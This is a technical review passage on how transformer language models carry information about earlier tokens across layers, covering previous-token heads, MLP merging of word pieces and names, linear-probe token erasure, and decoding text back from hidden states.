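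Other recent work suggests that a model's final training objective doesn't fully determine how it represents text. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaDA with Qwen2.5, a causal model, and Dream-7B, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights. In LLaDA, vectors barely changed direction from one layer to the next through the first 13 layers. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream-7B had such a stretch, and Dream-7B's pattern stayed close to Qwen2.5's despite its diffusion training. Similarity between layers doesn't measure which tokens a vector contains, but these results mean that Dream-7B would be a poor test of what diffusion training does by itself.

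Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, found a lasting effect in the opposite direction. They further trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder, and its French counterpart on biomedical text. Some versions learned to predict masked tokens throughout, while others switched to a causal mask and next-token prediction before returning to masked training.

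The two kinds of model differed most in the first eight layers, where the differences were 5 to 44 times as large as those between two masked-only models with different random seeds. In the later layers, the ratio was close to one. Returning to the masked objective didn't undo the early changes, even when the masked phase was as long as the causal one. The requirements of the output may therefore be a better guide to the top layers than to the bottom ones, which can still reflect an earlier objective.

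The causal phase also affected how much of a long text one vector represents. Touchent and de la Clergerie inserted an invented medical fact into documents of 512 to 8,192 tokens. They tested whether a classifier could detect it from the vector at BERT's start marker, which researchers often use to represent a whole text. Accuracy was 62.2% with the causal phase and 51.6% without it. If half the documents contained the fact, 51.6% would be barely better than guessing, even though the start marker can attend to the whole document.

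Voita and colleagues proposed that masked training gives better general-purpose representations because a causal model represents neither the past nor the future well. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) weakens this conclusion by showing that causal training followed by masked training produces better encoders than masked training alone. This result is consistent with the layer-by-layer patterns, since the final phase still trains the model to predict masked tokens. But it shows that even if information about tokens fades in a causal model's upper layers, this doesn't necessarily make the model's weights a worse starting point for an encoder.

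Touchent and de la Clergerie changed the mask and the objective together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects either. They mention a training method that could help, masked next-token prediction, in which the model predicts a masked token from the vector at the position just before it. Because the token is hidden, the model can attend to both sides without seeing the answer. Own tokens should fade towards the top of such a model if the objective causes the fading, and stay prominent if the causal mask does.

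## How earlier tokens arrive and how they are merged

Attention heads in the early layers copy neighbouring tokens into a position's vector, and MLPs then combine them into representations of whole words and names. Researchers have confirmed both steps by intervening in models, but they have not yet identified what makes the separate tokens harder to read afterwards.

### What a previous-token head adds

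A head multiplies the vectors it copies by a matrix, $W_{OV}$, which is the product of two narrower matrices. Ferrando and colleagues describe these as a value matrix, which shrinks a vector to the head's width, and an output matrix, which expands the result to the width of the residual stream. In Llama-2-7b, the vector goes from 4,096 dimensions to 128 and back.

Consider an ideal previous-token head in the first layer, which gives position *t* − 1 a weight of one. After the attention step, and ignoring all other heads, the vector at *t* is

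$$m_t = e(x_t) + e(x_{t-1})\,W_V W_O,$$

where *e*(*x*) is a token's embedding. The head does this at every position, so it writes a second copy of the text into the residual stream, shifted one place to the right.

The matrices keep this copy distinct from the original, as the rotations do in the capacity estimate. "Star" has a different direction as the preceding token than as the current token. A linear probe for offset −1 can use the transformed embeddings as its weight rows, and it will mostly ignore the current token as long as the two sets of directions overlap little.

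A head, unlike a rotation, squeezes everything it copies through 128 dimensions. One token fits easily, because among 32,000 random codes of that width, the closest wrong code has a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the right one. But by the capacity formula, 128 dimensions can hold only about six equally strong tokens, so a head that copies a vector containing many tokens will blur them.

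### Heads that mix several tokens

Real heads seldom attend to just one position. Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to offset −1 and 20% to offset −2. It transforms both tokens with the same matrices, so a probe that used only this head's output to predict the token at −2 would keep predicting the token at −1, which has more weight.

A second head with different weights solves the problem. Let it give 30% to offset −1 and 50% to offset −2, and let the two heads write in separate directions. The probe can then double each token's score from the second head and subtract its score from the first:

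| Offset | Twice the second head | Minus the first head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The token at −1 cancels out, so a probe can separate two tokens even if no head isolates either of them. Combining heads this way also adds noise.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found mixed heads of this kind in a small four-layer language model. Its clearest previous-token head gives the preceding token only about 60% of its attention, and most other heads in the same layer also favour recent tokens to some degree. Bushnaq and colleagues split the layer's weight matrices into simple parts. Removing one part of the query matrix, which helps determine where heads attend, sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other part of that matrix had no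 distinguishable effect.

They also compared the directions that these heads read from and write to. The heads overlapped about as much as random matrices do, which weakly suggests that they carry different information about recent tokens. If so, information about the preceding token reaches the vector through several narrow channels at once, and a probe can use all of them.

### How GPT-2 finds the preceding token

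GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has a much purer previous-token head, L4H11, in its fifth layer (layers and heads are numbered from zero). On average, this head gives the preceding position about a hundred times as much attention as any other offset. Of the model's 144 heads, 69 attend most to the preceding position, but most of them are far less selective.

L4H11 in GPT-2 finds the preceding token using information that earlier heads have written into the residual stream, rather than by looking up the preceding position in the position embeddings. When researchers averaged those embeddings in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared one embedding, the head still found the preceding token. It failed when they stopped every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers.

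Those earlier heads use a cruder method to find the preceding position. They give higher scores to later positions, and the causal mask rules out everything after the current one. They also give low scores to tokens that match the current token, which rules out the current position and leaves the preceding one as the latest. This method fails when the same token occurs twice in a row. L4H11 appears to combine the signals from several such heads into a cleaner one.

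Another intervention showed that later layers use what L4H11 copies. GPT-2 was repeating the phrase "ninja turtle pirate", and after "ninja" it gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. Researchers then made L4H11 copy "ninja" to the position of "pirate" instead of the position of "turtle", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65%. Without the doubling, little changed, perhaps because the earlier heads still supplied the correct information. Information about the preceding token probably arrives in several layers, roughly at first and more precisely by the fifth.

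### Reaching further back

L4H11 copies the hidden state at the preceding position, not just the token embedding, so it can also carry information that heads in earlier layers added there about other tokens. Stacked heads can therefore move information from further back than any one of them attends.

Take "Rain fell on Paris" again, and write *r*, *f*, *o* and *p* for the four embeddings. Let a head in the first layer look one place back and apply the matrix *A*, and let a head in the second layer look two places back and apply *B*. After the first layer, the vector at "fell" is *f* + *rA* and the vector at "Paris" is *p* + *oA*. The second head copies the vector at "fell" to "Paris":

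$$h = p + oA + (f + rA)B = p + oA + fB + rAB$$

All four tokens are now in one vector. One is unchanged and the others have been multiplied by *A*, *B* and *AB*, so a linear probe could in principle tell them apart. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the window can double with every layer in this way, to eight tokens after three layers and 32 after five.

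If the model instead has a previous-token head in each of three layers, with matrices *A*, *B* and *C*, the tokens reach "Paris" by overlapping routes:

$$h = p + o(A + B + C) + f(AB + AC + BC) + rABC$$

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) give a general count of these routes in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. In each layer, a token can pass through any one of *H* heads or through none, which gives $(H+1)^\ell$ routes over *ℓ* layers. Three layers with one head each have eight routes, matching the terms above. The first ten layers of Llama-2-7b, with 32 heads each, have more than a quadrillion, though few of them can carry much information.

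The simplest alternative is one head per offset, all in the same layer. Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a transformer can collect the preceding *n* − 1 tokens with either *n* − 1 heads in one layer or *n* − 1 layers of one head each. Their proofs assume heads that can attend to exactly one position and aren't evidence that trained models use either design.

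| Arrangement | Layers | Heads in total | Vector at "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per offset | 1 | 3 | $p + oA + fB + rC$ |
| One step back in every layer | 3 | 3 | $p + o(A+B+C) + f(AB+AC+BC) + rABC$ |
| Doubling the distance | 2 | 2 | $p + oA + fB + rAB$ |

These arrangements would produce different probe results. With one head per offset, all three earlier tokens become readable at the same layer, and their signals can be equally strong. With one step back in every layer, they become readable one layer at a time and get weaker with distance. Suppose each head gives 60% of its weight to the preceding position, its matrices preserve length, and contributions arriving by different routes are perpendicular. If we ignore what the other 40% brings in, then after three layers "Paris" would make up 40% of the vector's squared length, "on" 43%, "fell" 15% and "Rain" 2%. Read-out accuracy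 can therefore fall with distance even if no layer removes anything.

A single head can also store several tokens in a form that a linear probe can't read. Rajaraman and colleagues trained transformers with one head per layer on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous *k*. Two layers could learn *k* = 4 and three layers *k* = 8, both above their limits for attention-only models with fixed attention patterns. They prove that three layers can handle any *k*, given layer normalization and enough numerical precision. In their construction, the head's weight doubles with each step back, which encodes the order of the tokens like the digits of a binary number. If a trained model used this scheme, its vectors would contain all *k* tokens, but a linear probe would find only the one with the largest weight.

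### Where heads look in larger models

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention goes to "sinks", such as the start marker, which absorb attention when a head has nothing useful to copy. The table shows how much of the rest goes to nearby tokens, with the average for each position calculated from Oskin's figures.

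| Distance back | Share of non-sink attention | Average per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own token) | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2–8 | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| 9–16 | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 17–64 | 12.7% | 0.3% |

Most of the remaining attention goes to tokens at least 65 places back. The preceding token gets about three times as much attention as a typical token two to eight places back, a much smaller advantage than it has in L4H11.

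Specialized heads are rare in Mistral-7B. The preceding token is the main target of 214 heads, but across all heads, the median head gives only 23% of its non-sink attention to its main target. Most tokens therefore arrive in mixtures, and a probe has to combine heads to separate them. How much of a token arrives depends on both its attention weight and the length of its vector after the head's matrices have transformed it.

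*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of chaining in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The study examined induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, "San" has been followed by two different tokens, and the model has to use the wider context to choose between them.

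Saanum and colleagues built artificial sequences with this kind of ambiguity and switched off one previous-token head in the 14th layer. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context, so the previous-token head must have supplied information about context that the induction head needed. They infer that a chain of such heads had passed this information along, but they did not trace a token through the chain. They also found a head in the 15th layer that attends to several preceding tokens directly, so the model may combine both methods.

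### How local the early layers are

If early layers mainly collect neighbouring tokens, deleting the distant context should barely change their hidden states. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tested this on text from the Pile. They ran each prompt in full, then again with only its last few tokens, and compared the two hidden states at the final position. They subtracted the average hidden state before computing the cosine similarity, because all positions share a large component that would make any two vectors look alike.

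With the last five tokens, the similarity was much higher in the early layers. It fell gradually over roughly the first ten layers, then levelled off, with a small rise at the last layer. Even in the early layers it was below one, and ten tokens of context usually didn't bring it close to one. The team calls this a "soft specialisation" in nearby tokens.

The team also cut prompts down to the position's own token and a start marker, to test whether the early vectors are similar only because that token still dominates them. Similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even after the first layer, so the nearest tokens affect the vector almost immediately.

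The result also depended on the type of token. With ten tokens of context, similarity after the first layer was extremely high for alphabetic tokens that aren't common words. Many of these are pieces of longer words. Similarity was lower for common words and lowest for punctuation. The team suggests that the model has to assemble word pieces before it can do much else with them, whereas information about a whole clause can start accumulating in a comma's vector immediately. Truncation may also change the vector of an ordinary full stop near the start of the shortened text by turning it into a sink.

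In the comments, a reader objected that the graph doesn't show early layers specializing in nearby tokens. The curves for five and ten tokens of context fall almost in parallel, so the model seems to read tokens five to ten places back in the same layers as closer ones. Most of the fall in the ten-token curve also comes early, which suggests that the early layers read more distant tokens too. One of the researchers replied that they count both five and ten tokens as local, and meant only that early layers attend less to tokens 100 places back. But as the reader pointed out, the test included no cuts at that distance.

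The reader suggested measuring attention distances directly, which Oskin did for Mistral-7B. In every group of layers, between 48% and 57% of non-sink attention goes to the current token and the 64 before it. This supports the objection, but only for attention weights and in a different model. The truncation test shows that the nearest tokens have the most influence on early vectors, but it doesn't establish a distance beyond which early layers stop attending. Cuts at 50, 100 and 200 tokens would help to find one. High similarity means that the vector depends mainly on the last five tokens, not that a probe can identify them.

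### How an MLP can merge two tokens

After attention, the vector contains the sum of separate contributions from "Star" and "Wars". To represent the film, the model needs a feature that responds to the pair but not to either token alone. A linear read-out of the sum can't do this, because "Star" adds the same amount to its score whether "Wars" or "Trek" follows.

An MLP neuron can detect a specific combination of the current token and a token copied from an earlier position. In simplified form, it multiplies the vector by a row of weights, adds a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Suppose its weights give 1 if the current token is "Wars" and 1 if the copied token is "Star", and its constant is −1.5. "Star Wars" then gives 0.5, while "Star Trek" and "Clone Wars" each give −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero for them. When the neuron is active, it adds its own output vector,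 which can represent the film, to the residual stream.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts the early evidence for such neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which their model received as "Libert" and "arian". They introduced the term "detokenization" for the way early layers map the pieces of a word to its meaning. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on MLP neurons to distinguish n-grams (short sequences of tokens) and found neurons for compound words. These findings are correlational, so a neuron may respond to a word without causing later layers to recognize it.

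### Interventions on split words

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* provides causal evidence from Llama-2-7b. Its experiments split words that the tokenizer would normally keep whole, so the vector that the model produces near its last layer for the unsplit word can serve as the reference for a successful merge. "Poor" merges well when split into "po" and "or", while "error" merges badly when split into "err" and "or".

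To isolate the effect of attention, the experimenters paired words that share their last token, such as "error" and "poor", which both end in "or". They replaced the second layer's attention output at that token in one word with the output from the other word, then ran the rest of the model. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the vector for the other word, more than replacing any other single component did.

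Another experiment isolated the MLP by using pairs of words that share their first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Replacing the second layer's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because attention copies nearly the same thing for both words, while replacing the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. Together, the two experiments show that attention delivers the first token and the MLP combines it with the last.

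Attention had a much weaker effect in ordinary text. For pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", replacing the attention output closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. The intervention measures how much the copied token changes the vector near the last layer, not whether a probe could find it, so "the" may still be in the vector at "cat". For the same reason, the lack of any effect in the first layer doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that the last position has received nothing by then.

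Longer words provide causal evidence of chaining. Corrupting the vectors at the middle tokens of a split word, without changing the tokens themselves, made the word merge less well, so the middle positions must pass on information about the first token. In five-token words, each successive position passed it on about one layer later. Corrupting all middle positions at once lowered the similarity by at most 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words, which suggests much of the information also travels directly.

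All twelve models tested showed the same two steps, but at different speeds. Models that encode the distance between tokens with rotary embeddings, such as Llama and Pythia, took one to five layers to close 80% of the gap for two-token words. Models that learn a separate embedding for each position, such as GPT-2, took five to ten. The paper suggests, without testing it, that models with learned position embeddings first have to compute which position comes just before. This fits GPT-2 small, where the sharpest previous-token head relies on earlier layers to identify that position.

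*From Tokens to Words* found that in two-token words, the last token attends strongly to the first in layers 2 and 3, and very little in later layers.

### Interventions on names

The split-word results may not apply to "Star Wars" or most other names, because these are not artificially split words. The closest evidence comes from the Google DeepMind team, who studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model could usually name. Most athletes' sport can't be inferred from one token of their name, so the model has to combine several.

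The team found that the first two layers bring the name's tokens together at its last position. The sport is still poorly readable there after those two layers, but becomes linearly readable over the next five. To test whether those five layers need further information from other positions, the team removed all text before the name and replaced the attention outputs of those layers, and of all later ones, with averages. A linear read-out after the seventh layer still identified the sport in 85% of cases, and later layers raised this to 94%. Guessing among three equally common sports would give 33%.

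For two-token names, a sum of two vectors can replace the first two layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. One vector is looked up in a table of first names and the other in a table of surnames. The two tables use separate subspaces, so "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname. This sum is nearly the formula for an ideal previous-token head, and it was recovered from a trained model. The experiments show that MLPs can turn such a sum into facts about a person, but they don't test whether the name's tokens remain readable afterwards.

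### From "Star" and "Wars" to one name

These results suggest the following sequence at "Wars". Here *w* and *s* are the embeddings of "Wars" and "Star", *A* is the combined effect of the heads that copy "Star", and *F* is a feature for the film.

| Stage | Vector at "Wars" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $w$ | True by design |
| Attention copies "Star" | $w + sA$ | Interventions on split words and athletes' names |
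| MLPs recognize the pair | $w + sA + F$ | Interventions on split words and athletes' names |
| Both tokens become hard to read | Unknown | Inferred from falling probe accuracy |

The MLPs add *F* to the stream but leave *w* and *sA* there at their original strength, so merging does not by itself make the tokens unreadable. Something else has to happen for the read-out to fall as steeply as it does in token erasure.

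The model might remove the tokens. The neuron that recognizes "Star Wars" could add *F* − *w* − *sA* instead of *F*, cancelling both. It wouldn't have to cancel them completely, because in the idealized model with 4,096 dimensions, removing just over half the length of a token's vector can lower its read-out accuracy from 99% to 19%.

The other possibility is that the rest of the vector outgrows them. It would have to roughly double in length to produce the same fall. Hidden states may grow at every position as layers add to them, but that can't explain why accuracy falls more steeply at the ends of names. The extra growth there would have to come from *F*, and *F* would have to vary enough between names that a probe couldn't learn to ignore it.

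The two explanations predict different things for the token before the name. In "the movie Star Wars", outgrowing should make both "movie" and "Star" harder to read at "Wars", while targeted removal should make only "Star" harder to read. Feucht and colleagues' highest erasure scores imply that tokens outside the sequence became easier to read, which favours removal, though the sequences with those scores are few and heavily selected.

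Suppressing the last token of a word could also plausibly help a model, because a last token that stays prominent can evidently lead it to predict the wrong next token. When *Inside the LLM Word Factory* split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the merge failed, and the model's predictions for the next token included "raft", as if "d" were the start of "draft". This example doesn't show that models actually suppress the last token.

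Nobody appears to have connected the two lines of research directly. One could switch off the early MLPs at the last token of a word or name, then retrain Feucht and colleagues' probes on the altered vectors. If the probes could still recover "Star" and "Wars", the MLPs would be responsible for the drop in probe accuracy, whether they remove the information about those tokens or make it harder to read.

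## Checking whether a token the probe misses is gone

A token may still be in the hidden state after a linear probe can no longer recover it. From a single middle-layer vector, a non-linear decoder can reconstruct about half of a 16-token passage, although much of the reconstruction comes from what the decoder has learned about language. Even when a decoder can recover a token, the model may not use it.

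### Four explanations for falling accuracy

Take the probe that looks for "Star" in the hidden state at "Wars", and write that hidden state as

$$h = a\,u + r,$$

where *u* is the direction that stands for "Star" as the preceding token, *a* is the strength of that component, and *r* is everything else in the vector. The probe's accuracy can fall for four reasons:

| Explanation | What happens in the vector | Test | Result that would support it |
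|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A later layer cancels the component, so *a* shrinks | Measure how much of the component remains | Little remains, and other decoders fail too |
| Change of direction | The token moves from *u* to another direction | Train a new probe at the later layer | Accuracy returns |
| Non-linear encoding | No single direction stands for the token | Train a non-linear decoder on the same vectors | It beats the linear probe by more than guessing can explain |
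| Drowning | *a* stays the same while *r* grows | Compare the size of the component with the size of the rest | The component keeps its size but becomes a smaller share |

If a new probe trained at each layer also misses the token, this rules out only a change in the token's direction. The new probe can learn the token's direction at that layer, but it is still linear. It can't recover a component the model has cancelled or read a token that is encoded non-linearly, and large unrelated components interfere with it as much as with the old probe.

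Feucht and colleagues trained separate probes for every layer, so a change of direction at all positions can't explain the decline they found. A change only at the ends of names might explain it, because each probe learned one matrix for all kinds of positions and could miss a direction that the model uses only at some of them. Training probes on name endings alone would test this.

In a non-linear code, two numbers in the vector might have the same sign when the preceding token is "Star" and opposite signs when it is "Clone". The sign of their product identifies the token, but no weighted sum of the two numbers can. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports a non-linear code in GRUs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, learned to memorize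 and repeat a sequence by storing each token as a magnitude instead of a direction. Networks with 128 dimensions or more gave each position its own linear subspace. This suggests that networks are more likely to use non-linear codes when they have few dimensions, which would make such codes less likely in a vector with 4,096 dimensions, though a GRU may not be a good guide to a transformer.

A non-linear decoder may recover a token even when the token is encoded linearly, because it can estimate the larger components that obscure the token and subtract them. Only measuring the token's component directly can distinguish this case from a non-linear code.

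### Measuring removal directly

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of removal in a four-layer language model with 512-dimensional vectors. They followed the output *b* of one attention head in the first layer and measured how much of it the residual stream still contained:

$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{h \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

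The ratio is about one when the whole output is present and zero when none of it is. On 300 samples of training text, the median stayed near one through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the direction opposite to the output and together cancelled about 91% of it.

To test whether the later heads were responding to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the earlier head's output from the vectors that the later heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the cancellation depended on the later heads reading that output.

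It is less clear that the model lost any information about tokens. The first head appeared to make some predictions more likely than others, such as "bottom" over "top", and it did so almost as much when the experimenters replaced its input with unrelated text. At least part of its output must therefore be nearly the same for every text, so cancelling that part would remove little or no information about the tokens.

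The same measurement could test token erasure. One would take the component that attention copies from "Star" to "Wars", subtract the average of that component over many preceding tokens, and follow the projection ratio through the layers. A ratio that drops at the ends of names but not elsewhere would suggest targeted removal. If the ratio stayed near one while the vector grew, the token's component would still be present but would make up a smaller share of the vector. The ratio would also drop if the model cancelled the component and rewrote the token in another direction, so the test also needs a retrained probe.

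### Decoding a passage with Rep2Text

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a passage a language model can reconstruct from the hidden state at the passage's last token. They ran 16-token passages from Wikipedia through a target model and kept the last token's vector from one layer. A small non-linear network, the adapter, turned that vector into 16 vectors that a second language model could take in place of token embeddings. The second model, the decoder, then wrote out the passage.

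Zhao and colleagues kept the decoder frozen in the main experiments. They trained the adapter on 640,000 passages and tested it on 1,000 others. Each layer had its own adapter, so a change of direction between layers shouldn't lower the scores.

Their main measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that the original and the reconstruction share, in any order. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. Recall *R* is the shared count divided by the length of the original, and precision *P* is the shared count divided by the length of the reconstruction. With equal weight on each,

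$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2RP}{R+P}.$$

One original passage was "Rob James may refer to: Rob James (singer) (", and the decoder wrote "Mark Jones Mark Jones may refer to: Mark Jones (singer) (". They share four words: "may", "refer", "to" and "singer". The original has eight words and the reconstruction ten, so recall is 0.5, precision is 0.4 and ROUGE-1 is 0.44. The shared words belong to a standard Wikipedia formula. The decoder got the name wrong, and the name is the only part that distinguishes this passage from many others.

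For 16-token passages, ROUGE-1 was 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Gemma-7B, each at its best layer. This is the basis for saying that the method recovers about half the tokens. Scores fell as passages got longer:

| Tokens in passage | Target and decoder | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
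| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and the topic score is another language model's rating of whether the subject is the same. ROUGE-1 probably overstates the results for long passages, because any two long English texts share words such as "the" and "of". A high ROUGE-2 score is less likely to occur by chance, and ROUGE-2 falls much faster.

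### How much the decoder fills in

Zhao and colleagues ran two controls to test how far the decoder relies on the vector, both with Mistral-7B as the target and Llama-3.2-3B as the decoder. In the mismatched control, they paired each vector with an unrelated passage during training, so the adapter could learn only what Wikipedia passages look like in general. Token F1, which measures token overlap, fell from 0.48 to 0.09, so general knowledge of Wikipedia explains little of the score by itself.

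In the reversed-order control, the adapter and decoder had to produce the words of the passage backwards. Token F1 was 0.42, only slightly below the normal result. Language models are trained on little reversed text, so most of the score can't come from the decoder continuing familiar phrases from left to right.

Neither control measures how much the decoder can add once it has a clue. Given the topic of a passage, the decoder can predict many of the words. One original began "List of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film" and later mentioned 18 films. The reconstruction was the right kind of list, but it gave the 80th awards and 14 films, and it still scored 0.77 on token F1.

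The training losses allow a rough estimate of how much the vector and the decoder each contribute. Sixteen tokens drawn at random from the decoder's vocabulary of about 128,000 would take 272 bits to specify. With mismatched vectors, the loss was 3.078 per token, or at most about 71 bits for the whole passage, so what the decoder has learned about such text accounts for at least 200 of the 272 bits. With the correct vectors, the loss was 1.329 per token, which removes roughly another 40 bits. The vector therefore supplies about as much information as two or three random tokens, and the decoder uses this to recover about half of an ordinary passage. The estimate is rough because the training loss includes a smoothing term and is computed with the decoder given the true preceding tokens.

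Zhao and colleagues report no own-token baseline, and the earliest layer they report is the fourth or fifth, depending on the model. Their results therefore don't show how much the decoder could predict from the last token alone.

Recovery looks much lower under a stricter measure. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) trained decoders on last-layer vectors and counted a token only if it appeared in the right place. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, accuracy on web text fell from 34.8% with 16 tokens to 11.2% with 64 and 5.3% with 512. At 512 tokens, accuracy was 5.0% for a small causal transformer that Badger trained from scratch and 4.7% for one with random weights, so training added almost nothing that the decoder could recover.

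Recovery also depends on how predictable the text is. With 16-token inputs, decoders for BERT-large recovered 40.2% of tokens from general web text and 72.3% from mathematical text. A transformer that Badger trained to store and reproduce its input recovered 95.4% of the tokens in 256-token texts, so a single vector can hold far more than it does after ordinary training.

### Comparing the depths with the linear results

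In Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 is 0.46 at layer 5, peaks at 0.48 at layers 10 and 15, and falls to 0.40 by layer 30. The peak begins near layer 10, where linear probes on the similar Llama-3-8b have already lost much of their accuracy at the ends of names. The peak is shallow, though, and the best layer varies between models. Mistral-7B scores highest at layer 15, Llama-3.2-3B scores almost the same from layer 4 to layer 13, and Gemma-7B scores highest at layer 26 of 28.

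A linear probe must predict the exact token at one offset, whereas ROUGE-1 counts any word from the passage that the decoder produces, in any position. Attention can still be bringing in information about tokens further back while the nearest ones become harder to read, so the ROUGE-1 score can rise as probe accuracy at offset −1 falls. The passages also end at arbitrary points, many of which are not the ends of names.

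The decoder can also recover words from a representation of their combined meaning. Once the vector represents the film *Star Wars*, a language model can write both words, even if the vector has no readable component for either token. The comparison with linear probes would be more direct if the decoder's output were scored separately at each offset, and separately for passages that end in names and those that don't.

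Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, come closest to that comparison. They took the hidden state at the last token of a name and fed it back into the same model as an input embedding, together with one trained vector that prompts the model to write the name. Using states from the middle layers, models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. For arbitrary three-token sequences, the best result was 9%.

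Part of the 65% comes from guessing. Phi-2, one of the best models, reproduced 33% of names from the last token's embedding alone, and some names had just one token. The middle layers still add about 30 percentage points. How often a name occurred in training data mattered more than how many tokens it had, which suggests the model recognizes familiar names as units and can spell them out again.

These results fit an account of token erasure in which the model replaces separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. The component for "Star" may be gone even though the information that the name contains "Star" remains. A linear probe could learn to answer "Star" from the representation of the film alone, but most of the names Feucht and colleagues tested never occurred in the probes' training text.

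### Why different vectors need not be readable

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a causal transformer almost surely gives every possible prompt, up to a fixed length, a different final vector at its last token. This may seem to show that no token is ever lost. The proof assumes that the model is built from real-analytic functions (a class of smooth functions), that its initial weights are drawn from a continuous probability distribution, and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps.

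For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two vectors differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving two prompts the same vector. Gradient steps don't change this, because they can't map a region with volume into a set without any. A test of 100,000 prompts found no identical vectors in about five billion comparisons.

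The theorem shows that the vectors differ, but not by how much or in what way. A good encryption scheme also gives every message a different output, and no linear probe could read the messages from those outputs. For a linear probe to find "Star", the token has to shift the vector in a similar way across many sentences, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. This holds only for ideal vectors with unlimited precision. By the counting bound, a vector stored at finite precision has fewer possible values than there are prompts of several thousand tokens, so some of those prompts must share a vector. Even for short prompts, a token's effect on the vector can be too small to read in practice. So it makes sense to call a token removed when too little of its information remains to use with realistic precision,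 data and computing power.

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured how easily prompts can be confused with each other in Llama-3 and Qwen models. Rounding the hidden states to 8 bits produced no identical vectors, but rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. For the prompts that were hardest to tell apart, separation per differing token shrank as the prompts got longer. The distance between vectors grew with depth, mainly because the vectors themselves grew, so this doesn't show that later layers are easier to read.

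Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the hidden states at every position. It finds the first token, then tries candidates for the second until the model's output matches the observed vector, and so on. Each vector only has to identify one new token after a known beginning. In tests on GPT-2 small, the algorithm recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens.

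With only the last vector, one would have to search over whole prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to do that to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also uses the vectors at all positions, explains that the theorem guarantees a single correct answer, but the answer can still be hard to compute.

### Whether the model uses what can be read

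A later position doesn't need to store an earlier token if the model can fetch it directly through attention. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu et al., 2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B with 100 names and five short prompts. One prompt stated the name printed on a badge and then asked for that name.

They stopped the position that produces the answer from attending to the name, by setting those attention weights to zero and leaving all the others unchanged. The words after the name could still attend to it, and the answer position could still attend to those words. If the name had been stored at the positions of those later words, the model could have copied it from there. Instead, almost every answer gave a wrong name or no name.

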